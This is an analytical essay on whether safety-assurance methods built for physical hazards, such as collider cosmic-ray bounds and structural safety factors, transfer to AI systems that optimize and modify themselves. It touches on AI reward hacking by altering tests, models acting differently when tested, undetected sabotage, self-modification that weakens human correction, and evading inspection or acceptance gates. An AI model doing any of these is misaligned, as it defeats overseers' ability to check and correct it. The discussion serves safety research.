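# Whether safety assurance built for fixed physical laws transfers to AI that optimizes and modifies itself

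## What physical safety arguments assume about the hazard

Safety assurance means building a reasoned case, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write down the argument, its evidence and its assumptions as a safety case. Physicists have made similar cases about their own experiments. These methods were developed for hazards that obey fixed physical laws, such as wind, heat and radiation, and some researchers now want to apply them to artificial intelligence. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students called for a compulsory calculation of whether an advanced AI might escape human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* compares this to the physicist Arthur Compton's estimate, before the first atomic bomb test, of the chance that the bomb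 would ignite the atmosphere.

Whether such methods transfer to AI depends on two assumptions that physical safety arguments seldom need to state. The indifference assumption is that the hazard does not seek out the cases in which the safety argument fails. The stationarity assumption is that the rules governing the hazard stay the same after the safety check. Gravity satisfies both, but a learned system (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote) may satisfy neither. It may be an optimizer, which searches for the options that score highest on some measure. It may also be capable of self-modification, which means changing its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), memory, tools or learning procedure. The claim at issue is that assurance built for fixed physical laws works less well, or not at all, for such a system.

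This section considers three methods of safety assurance. A natural-experiment bound is an upper limit on a risk, inferred from natural events that were at least as severe and caused no harm. The best-known example is the argument from cosmic rays that particle colliders are safe. A margin of safety is the amount by which capacity exceeds the greatest expected demand, as when a cable that can hold fifty tonnes will carry at most ten. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps.

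### Wiener's two devils

The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the contrast behind this dispute in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He described the scientist as playing a game against disorganization, and asked whether the opponent is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. The Manichaean devil is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and switches to another when we begin to work the policy out. The Augustinian devil is "the measure of our own weakness", not a power in itself. Discovering its policy may take all our ability, but once we have done so, it will not change the policy to confuse us again.

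In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener calls nature Augustinian, meaning that it can be hard to understand but does not work against the people studying it. He quotes Einstein: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." A research physicist can therefore take as long as he needs over his experiments, without fearing that nature will discover his methods and change its behaviour in response. His success depends on his best moments, whereas a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert opponent punishes a single slip. Wiener also thought that scientists are easy to fool in war and politics because their work requires them to regard their opponent as honourable.

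Physicists can be comfortable partly because they can try again after a mistake, which is separate from whether the hazard works against them. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses the book's comparison between controlling a superintelligence and the hardest space missions. Earlier tests can only approximate the Martian atmosphere a lander meets on arrival, and one mistake can lose the craft. But Mars does not adapt to the lander's design, and the lessons of one crash remain true for the next attempt, so a hazard can leave little room for error and still satisfy both assumptions.

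Wiener's Manichaean devil violates both assumptions at once, like a poker player who looks for your weakness and changes his play when he notices that you have read him. But examples in Wiener's own chapter suggest that one violation can occur without the other. He describes a higher order of feedback, in which a machine uses past experience to regulate "whole policies of behavior" as well as single movements, and he identifies one aspect of this with learning. He also discusses the machines of W. Ross Ashby, another early cyberneticist. These begin with a more or less haphazard structure and come to look purposeful because patterns near equilibrium last and the others soon disappear. A machine of this sort can change its policy without trying to defeat anyone, so neither of Wiener's devils describes it.

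### A design that works and an attack that does not

Most engineering deals with the Augustinian devil, a hazard that does not try to defeat the design. A bridge builder needs one design that stands under the expected loads, and can stop looking once he has it. A security engineer needs a design that survives every attack the opponent can find. Both tasks have the same logical form, since each requires a design that holds in every case, but they differ in who determines the cases. The bridge builder lists the loads himself, using traffic counts and wind records. He can usually rank them too, so a deck that bears the heaviest lorry needs no separate test with bicycles. Nobody can list every attack or rank attacks so that one test covers the rest, and the opponent keeps finding new ones after the design is finished.

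LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* calls security a negative goal. A designer can check a positive goal, such as letting Alice read a file, by asking her to try, and she will complain if she can't. Keeping Lucifer from reading the file is a negative goal, so the designer has to check every route he might use, and Lucifer has no reason to report one that works. The textbook draws the computer as a graph whose nodes are configurations and whose links are possible transitions, with one node labeled "Bad". The defender must block every path to that node because an attacker needs only one.

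This difficulty arises even in programs that seem small enough to get right. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, examines cryptographic protocols, in which computers on a network exchange about two to five messages to establish each other's identity. A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 had a disastrous flaw that no one noticed for twelve years. When Alice sent Bob a signed key, Bob could remove the outer layer of encryption, re-encrypt the signed key for Charlie, and impersonate Alice. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham himself had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen years.

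One of Britain's largest banks put each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money.

Indifferent hazards such as scratches and magnets can garble the strip on the same card, but they will hardly ever turn one customer's account number into another's while leaving the PIN readable. The missing link between PIN and account is an unmodelled gap, a possibility in the real system that the safety argument's model leaves out. *Schneider on Security* similarly defines a vulnerability as an unintended aspect of a system's design, implementation or configuration. Accidental damage would almost never have exposed this gap,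 but the thief found it and taught the trick to others.

Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes "Murphy's computer", where a program has to cope with random faults, from "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. Engineers know a good deal about making software withstand random faults, and the bank's card would probably have passed a test for that.

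### One unsafe state in a million

The indifference assumption can greatly lower a risk estimate. Suppose a system has a million possible states and exactly one is unsafe. If the system visits states at random, the chance that 1,000 visits include the unsafe one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000, or about 0.1%. An engineer might accept that risk, depending on the harm, but a search through all million states is certain to find the unsafe one.

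That comparison is slightly unfair, because the search also makes a thousand times as many visits. Separating the two effects gives a more useful picture:

| How the system moves among the states | Steps | Chance of finding the unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| At random, repeats allowed | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| At random, repeats allowed | 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| Search with no repeats and no clues | 1,000 | 0.1% |
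| Search with no repeats and no clues | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Search with a clue that halves the field at each step | 20 | 100% |

At equal effort, then, blind search does little better than luck. Search becomes powerful when each step gives information about where the target is. If each step reveals which half of the remaining states contains the target, twenty steps are enough to find it among a million states, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Real optimizers fall between blind search and this ideal, but they do use such information. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates at each step which small change in the weights would improve the score.

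The example also assumes that the search targets the unsafe state. If that state scores poorly, the optimizer will steer away from it, making the system safer than if it moved at random. The danger arises when the unsafe state scores well. A program rewarded for passing tests, for instance, may score best by altering them.

### Optimization without malice

This arithmetic doesn't require ill will. Picking the largest of many numbers is enough to make an extreme value likely, as Scott Garrabrant shows in the essay *Optimization Amplifies*. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (The essay gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) In a million draws, about thirty-two exceed 4 on average, so the largest almost certainly does.

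Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in the target. A selector picks whichever number lies furthest from 0.499 out of a set scattered evenly between 0 and 1. With ten numbers, the pick may well be near either end, and moving the target to 0.501 makes hardly any difference. With a million numbers, the pick is almost certainly close to 1 when the target is 0.499 and close to 0 when it is 0.501. An error of 0.002 that is harmless under weak selection therefore reverses the outcome under strong selection. Safety models contain many errors this small, and engineers rightly ignore most of them when the only selection comes from wind and traffic.

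Garrabrant would leave an asteroid or a plague to scientists working with approximate estimates. For AI, he wants something closer to a mathematician's precision because AI optimizes, though he calls certainty an impossibly high standard. A fair reply is that people constantly optimize against one another and keep one another more or less in check without any deep theory of how people think. But this has only had to work among people of roughly similar ability, so it is weak evidence about systems far more capable than their overseers and better evidence about systems that are not. Engineers need experiments to determine whether they should treat a given trained model as an opponent.

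### Search and change need different remedies

Search and change defeat a safety argument in different ways. When search is the problem, the system is still the one the engineers checked, but their tests missed a gap that was already there. The remedy is a stricter check that looks for the worst case, or a limit on how hard the system can search. If the system has changed since the check, there may have been no gap to find at the time, in which case a stricter check would not have helped. The engineers have to prevent the change or check again after it.

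AI systems already commonly change without any search. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a classical safety case is settled once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements, and stays settled until the next design change or certification cycle. Aircraft software, for example, remains frozen after certification. But when a company builds a service on somebody else's language model, the supplier may update the model without notice, and evidence about the old version then no longer describes the product in use. Classical engineering handles change by certifying the system again, which presumes that the owner knows when a change has happened and has time to respond.

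Stationarity requires the rules governing a hazard to stay the same, but the hazard's condition can change. A steel beam rusts and will be weaker next year, but it rusts by rules that will still hold then, so an engineer can schedule the inspections now. A self-modifying program also obeys fixed rules, those of the chip it runs on, and a safety argument stated purely in terms of the chip would still hold after every rewrite of the program. But the claims people want to make about an AI system are usually about its behaviour, such as whether it refuses certain requests or accepts being switched off, and behaviour depends on the code and weights that the system can alter.

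Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the point to agents that can alter how they learn and make decisions. They argue that behavioural tests certify such an agent only as it was when tested. Their simplest illustration is a learner with one channel for task reward and another for human correction. As the system edits its own update rule, the weight on correction shrinks toward zero while the weight on reward stays high. The learner keeps improving at its task and the update procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction has less and less effect, even though the system is not hostile. Wang and colleagues derive this failure from theory and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems, so how often it occurs remains an open question.

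Rechecking a system after an update also takes more work than repeating the old tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that after an accepted update, a system can reach states or issue commands that lie outside the assumptions of its existing monitors and recovery routines. The safeguards therefore need revalidating along with the system. For each proposed change, the paper recommends recording what changed, which safeguard depends on it, what the engineers rechecked and which physical hazards remain unresolved.

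Some critics doubt that any amount of rechecking could be enough. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises, describes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that permanent control of a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a physical law forbids perpetual motion, whereas the premise about software is only that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Another of his premises, that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, bears directly on stationarity. An inspector who examines such a system would miss those parts, which is a serious problem for any check, including a repeated one. However, his conclusion is about guarantees that last forever,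 while engineers use assurance to show only that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A system that both optimizes and modifies itself needs both remedies, which are awkward to combine. Rechecking every change requires an acceptance gate, which admits or rejects each proposed self-modification. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyzes such gates mathematically. If the system searches for modifications that score well and pass the gate, it is also searching for ones that the gate admits by mistake.

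## Safety bounds drawn from what nature has already survived

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring near Geneva, 27 km around, where the European laboratory CERN collides protons at very high energy. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) answered for CERN that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been causing more violent collisions than the LHC's for billions of years.

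### Counting cosmic rays

The LHC collides two proton beams head-on at 7 TeV (trillion electron volts) per proton, so each collision has up to 14 TeV available for making new particles. A cosmic ray hits something almost at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. It therefore needs about 10^17 electron volts, roughly 7,000 times 14 TeV, to match the LHC. Physicists have observed cosmic rays with energies up to about 10^20 electron volts.

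At full rate, the LHC produces about a billion collisions per second in each of its two main detectors for roughly ten million seconds a year, or about 10^17 collisions per detector over ten years. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays of sufficient energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, that is about 250,000 per second, and more than 3 × 10^22 over 4.5 billion years. Dividing by the collisions in both detectors, Ellis and colleagues conclude that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth have already matched about 10^5 LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about 10^9 programmes without being destroyed.

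This argument doesn't require a theory of the hazard. If LHC collisions could make something that destroys planets, cosmic rays would have made it too, even if no physicist has thought of it. But physicists do have to know which natural events are at least as severe as the artificial ones, and here they can rank collisions by the energy available. They also rely on the stationarity assumption, that the laws governing collisions are the same now as they were three billion years ago, and the indifference assumption, that the dangerous outcomes aren't concentrated in exactly the collisions that cosmic rays never produce.

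### Fast products and slow ones

Particles made in LHC collisions can move much more slowly than those made by cosmic rays. Two LHC protons meet with opposite momenta, which can nearly cancel, so a heavy new particle might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The same particle made by a cosmic ray would move at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet. A stable black hole that crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second does no damage, but one that settles at the centre could absorb matter for billions of years. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that slow black holes are harmless. The simplest version of the argument left out this difference in speed.

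Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, try to close this gap. Most physicists think a black hole this small would evaporate, in about 10^-27 seconds according to Stephen Hawking's theory. But nobody has observed the process, so Giddings and Mangano begin by assuming, as a concession to the critics, that it doesn't happen.

Most black holes from such collisions would carry electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A charged object loses energy in matter in a well-understood way, whatever it is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. The Sun's long survival therefore completes the safety argument for charged black holes.

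A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and would scatter about once on its way through the Earth. Even the Sun could not stop it, but white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, could. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) gives the amount of matter along the diameter of a white dwarf with 1.2 times the Sun's mass, which is about five million times the amount along the Earth's diameter.

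The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short range. A trapped black hole would grow faster if the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength, were larger. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies to every possible crossover radius.

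With seven dimensions, for example, a black hole would take at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but at most about 80 million to consume a massive white dwarf, and some massive white dwarfs are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano had to choose their stars carefully, since a strong magnetic field drains a cosmic ray's energy before the ray reaches the surface. For neutron stars, which are denser still but highly magnetic, they considered those that orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays hit the companion, and any neutral black hole they make there flies on into the neutron star, unaffected by the field.

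The result holds only for the LHC's energies. When physicists began planning a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis, because at higher energies the relevant cosmic rays are rarer and stars are less able to stop what the collisions produce. A bound based on natural events covers only the range of those events, so a more powerful machine needs a new bound.

### Turning a record into a number

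Statisticians can convert a record without failures into an upper limit on risk. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of disaster. The probability that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. If none of 300 patients suffers liver failure on a new drug, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1%.

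*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Nobody could overlook the Sun disappearing, but a trial that never tests liver function will report no liver damage even if some occurred.

For the Earth's 10^5 LHC programmes, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 × 10^-5 per programme. For a population of eight billion, that limit corresponds to 240,000 expected deaths. The Sun's 10^9 programmes lower the limit to 3 × 10^-9, or about 24 expected deaths.

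In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent centred his criticism of earlier reports on this kind of multiplication. He examined two papers on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating in New York State in 2000. One gave an upper limit of 2 × 10^-8 on the risk of catastrophe over ten years and inferred that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 × 10^-8 is 1, so the limit is compatible with near-certain destruction within that time. The first version of the other paper called limits as weak as one in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

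Kent notes that these figures are bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. The second group withdrew its reassuring phrases and relied on physical theory instead. Kent objects that nobody had decided in advance how small a bound would be small enough. He derives a risk limit of about 10^-15 per year by analogy with radiation policy, placing no value on future generations. This is far below anything the RHIC papers could show from the astronomical record alone.

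### Records that only survivors can read

The Earth's record has another weakness that more years of survival would not fix. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if cosmic accidents destroyed most planets within a few thousand years, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would still look back on billions of quiet years. This observation selection effect excludes from the evidence every case in which the observers' own planet was destroyed.

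They propose relying on objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and other stars more than ten billion years old are still shining. The Sun provides a stronger bound than the Earth because it has received 10,000 times as many cosmic rays. Strictly, though, its survival is also subject to the selection effect, since nobody would be here to observe it if it had collapsed early on. White dwarfs elsewhere in the galaxy avoid this problem, which is a second advantage of Giddings and Mangano's approach.

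This remedy fails for one possible disaster. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and that a violent collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, because the light from the destruction would arrive together with the bubble. Ellis and colleagues rule out such bubbles partly by pointing out that the universe still exists, but the filter makes that kind of evidence unreliable.

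Tegmark and Bostrom use a different argument, based on when the Earth formed. If bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble arrived, yet the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude with 99.9% confidence that sterilizing catastrophes happen at most once per billion years, and they put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 per year.

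Kent replies in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that we can infer nothing from the formation date. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last five billion years as one that formed early. He is right about black holes, asteroids and strangelets, which threaten a planet only once it exists. His objection is weaker for vacuum bubbles, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom chiefly needed the argument, because a bubble would also sweep through a region where no planet had formed yet. His other objection, which applies to bubbles too, is that the accelerator figure depends on natural collisions outnumbering artificial ones a thousandfold in the relevant respect, whereas the ratio is only ten on the most cautious assumptions.

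### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these bounds depend on the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes in it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its reasoning holds. The full risk P(X) equals P(X|A)P(A), which covers the worlds where the reasoning holds, plus P(X|¬A)P(¬A), which covers the worlds where it fails. Their example uses a report that puts the risk at one in a billion:

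| | Probability | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Flawed argument | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The total is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the bottom row. Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

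A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. One of the RHIC papers takes about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case did not account for observation selection.

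*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the argument for the LHC's safety also changed. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 report then relied on Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned the work on dense stars. Johnson, a legal scholar, also worries that nearly everyone qualified to judge such an experiment has some connection with it. Four of the five members of the 2008 review group worked in CERN's theory division.

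As a remedy, Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments, so that the conclusion can still hold if one fails. They commend Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should stay charged and stop inside the Sun; if they are somehow both stable and neutral, they would already have destroyed white dwarfs. The first two arguments are less independent than they look, since the same quantum principles underlie evaporation and the loss of charge. The third draws on astronomy and could hold even if both of the others failed.

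The risk in the bottom row of the table needs rethinking for a system that optimizes. A mistake in the safety argument about black holes doesn't make a black hole any more dangerous, and one in a thousand may be a fair guess for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. But an optimizer that gains from whatever the argument overlooked will tend to find it. If a flaw leads to catastrophe half the time, the same 0.1% chance of a flaw gives a total risk of one in 2,000.

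### Minds, species and states

A natural-experiment bound for AI would need past cases that were at least as severe as the system in question, independent of one another, and subject to the same rules. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of natural hazards includes a hostile race of space-colonizing robots, so their limit does apply, in a sense, to AI that humans did not build. But they exclude disasters that become possible only once a civilization develops a certain technology. Their limit on natural risk extends to colliders because cosmic rays produce the same collisions. Nothing in nature trains neural networks, so any bound for AI has to come from things that resemble it in some other way.

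Human minds are the most obvious candidates for such a bound. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, many of them clever and some malicious, and none has destroyed humanity. Taken at face value, this record implies, by the rule of three, an upper limit of 3 × 10^-11 on the chance that any one mind would do so. But no human could make a thousand copies of themselves, think at many times the usual speed, or read and rewrite their own neurons. The record covers an AI system only while it has none of these advantages, and companies already run many copies of a single model at once.

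The hundred billion trials are also not independent, because people of similar ability keep one another in check. Would-be tyrants, for example, have needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse. Human brains also share an inheritance that changes very little over thousands of years, whereas a developer can change a model's training from one month to the next. The filter that Tegmark and Bostrom describe applies in full, since a person who had ended humanity would have left no one to record it. Smaller harms, such as fraud and murder, do appear in the human record, so it provides failure rates for them instead of a bound.

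Biological evolution has a longer record, and life has survived nearly four billion years of it. It is also closer to machine learning in one respect, because it selects variants by how well they reproduce, without anyone intending the result. But evolution works over generations, which gives competitors and prey time to evolve in response, while a software update can reach every copy of a program within hours. In what looks like a failure, evolution also produced one species with unusual general intelligence, which has driven many others to extinction.

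The surviving evolutionary record is hard to interpret. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that nobody can judge the general importance of catastrophes from the Earth's past alone, because observers evolve only where catastrophes allowed it. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls this effect an "anthropic shadow" when summarizing a later paper he wrote with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg. Certain kinds of catastrophe cannot appear in any observer's recent past, so people who reason from that past will tend to underestimate them.

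Firms and states come closest to self-modification. They pursue goals, look for loopholes in the laws that bind them, and rewrite their own charters and constitutions, sometimes including the rules for amending them. Firms are numerous, but few have had the power to endanger everyone. States have had more power, but there are only about two hundred of them, and even two hundred independent clean cases would leave an upper limit of 1.5% on the risk. States are also far from independent, since they copy one another's institutions and weapons and go to war in alliances. They differ from AI, too, because a government that wants to do something monstrous has to work through officials who may resign, leak or disobey. An organization that replaced those officials with copies of one model would lose that protection, and the history of states run by people would be weak evidence of how it would behave.

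### The record of models already deployed

People have used deployed AI models billions of times, and this use provides useful evidence about ordinary failures without requiring an analogy. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast how many failures a service will have. Each model gave 9,000 answers in total to 90 prompts. If none of a model's answers were harmful, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one in 3,000, or about 330 harmful answers a day at a million queries a day.

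Even that limit assumes 9,000 independent trials. If those trials are 100 answers to each of 90 prompts, the answers to each prompt may be so similar that the test amounts to 90 trials, and the limit is then about 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, for software in general, wrongly assuming independence sometimes hardly matters and sometimes makes reliability claims dangerously optimistic. Copies of one model share all their weights, so an event in the news or a change in a widely used tool could trigger the same fault in every copy on the same day.

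The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. Whether a model would cause a catastrophe may depend mainly on what its training produced. If so, a million conversations with one model are closer to one trial than to a million, and a hundred comparable models without a catastrophe would give a limit of 3% per model. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take 30 million independent trials without a failure.

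The collider argument had another advantage, which is that nature's record was vastly longer than the experiment. With AI, the future is likely to be longer than the past. If one starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in the next m trials after k clean ones is m/(k + m + 1):

| Clean trials so far | Trials to come | Chance of at least one failure |
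|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | about 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | about 50% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | about 91% |

The uniform prior is harsh because it leaves out any other reason to think the system safe. Still, the table shows why a billion uneventful conversations are much better evidence that the next thousand will be safe than that the next ten billion will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to do better by extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries in a small sample to the worst that a large deployment will encounter. The method assumes that past queries are representative of future ones, a form of the stationarity assumption.

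Finally, a record with no major incidents depends on how well failures are monitored as well as on how the model behaves. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would weaken that record, a problem that does not arise with cosmic rays, and subtle sabotage of a company's code might go undetected for months.

The record is still useful evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That inference is sensible because weeks of heavy use would have exposed many conceivable faults. Their absence should lower estimates of the risk, though it can't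 lower them to one in 10 million.

The record of one model is evidence about the next to the extent that the two are alike. Anthropic (2025) structured a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 so that its analysis would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles, and found that it did cover Opus 4.1. For the same reason, the company left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's deployment. Two later reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, each have a section on experience with prior models.

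*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts after a change, using the example of a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving situations. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter ones, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter situations add less and less, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is as safe as winter.

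That example is easier than the case AI developers face, because only the season changes and the car stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The old evidence also counts only to the extent that the assessor believes the new situation is no worse, and for a more capable model that belief is often disputed. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

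Newer models can also be better. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) logged 118 failures by AI coding agents over six weeks and replayed five of them on a current model. Three did not recur, even without the rules written to prevent them, while one, in which documentation fell out of step with the code, recurred in every run without the rules. The study covered one person's system, with three runs per condition, but it shows that old failures can mislead as easily as old successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an earlier result that, after a developer repairs a fault, it is more cautious to keep the whole history, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

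A clean record therefore supports claims about models that are no more capable than those in it and are used in similar ways, and about harms that would have come to light. METR drew a similar line in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), noting that Anthropic's claims covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Mythos Preview. Physicists who wanted to build a stronger collider could look for rarer and more energetic cosmic rays. AI developers have no stronger natural cases to look for, and their most advanced systems may never build up a public record. The August report disclosed an internal system, Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes it as somewhat more capable than the released Mythos 5.

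## Margins of safety and what happens when the load is chosen

When a structure's design has no long record of survival, engineers can make the structure stronger than it should ever need to be. They usually express this margin as a factor of safety, which is the capacity divided by the greatest expected demand. A cable that can hold fifty tonnes and is expected to carry at most ten has a factor of five. Aircraft have to be light, so their certification rules generally require a factor of only 1.5, and manufacturers compensate with careful testing and inspection.

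A factor of safety does not show how much the strength and the load vary. Suppose that the beams from a certain mill have an average strength of 300 and that the loads on them average 200, in the same units. The ratio of the averages is 1.5, but whether that is comfortable depends on how far individual beams and loads stray from the average. Structural engineers therefore also use the reliability index:

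β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μR and σR are the mean and standard deviation of the strength (R for resistance), and μS and σS are those of the load. The numerator is the average gap between strength and load, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap, provided strength and load are independent. So β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the chance of failure is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of −β.

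With standard deviations of 30 for strength and 20 for load, β is 100/√1,300, or about 2.8, and the chance of failure is about 0.3%. If both standard deviations double, β falls to 1.4 and the chance of failure rises to about 8%, although the ratio of the averages is still 1.5.

### Choosing the heaviest load

That calculation assumes that the load is drawn at random. Suppose instead that someone draws 1,000 loads from the same distribution and puts the heaviest on the same beam. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen load averages about 265, with a standard deviation of about 7. The reliability index falls to about 1.1 and the chance of failure rises to about 13%.

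| Candidate loads | Average of the heaviest | Chance of failure | Average strength needed to restore 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10 | 231 | 1.6% | 320 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 13% | 350 |
| 1,000,000 | 297 | 46% | 382 |

The last column shows that a beam one-sixth stronger carries the worst of 1,000 loads as reliably as the original carried a single random one, and that 27% more strength is enough for the worst of a million. The normal distribution has thin tails (extreme values are very rare), so a much wider search finds only a slightly heavier load. An engineer who knows the distribution and the number of candidate loads can therefore compensate for the search with a stronger beam.

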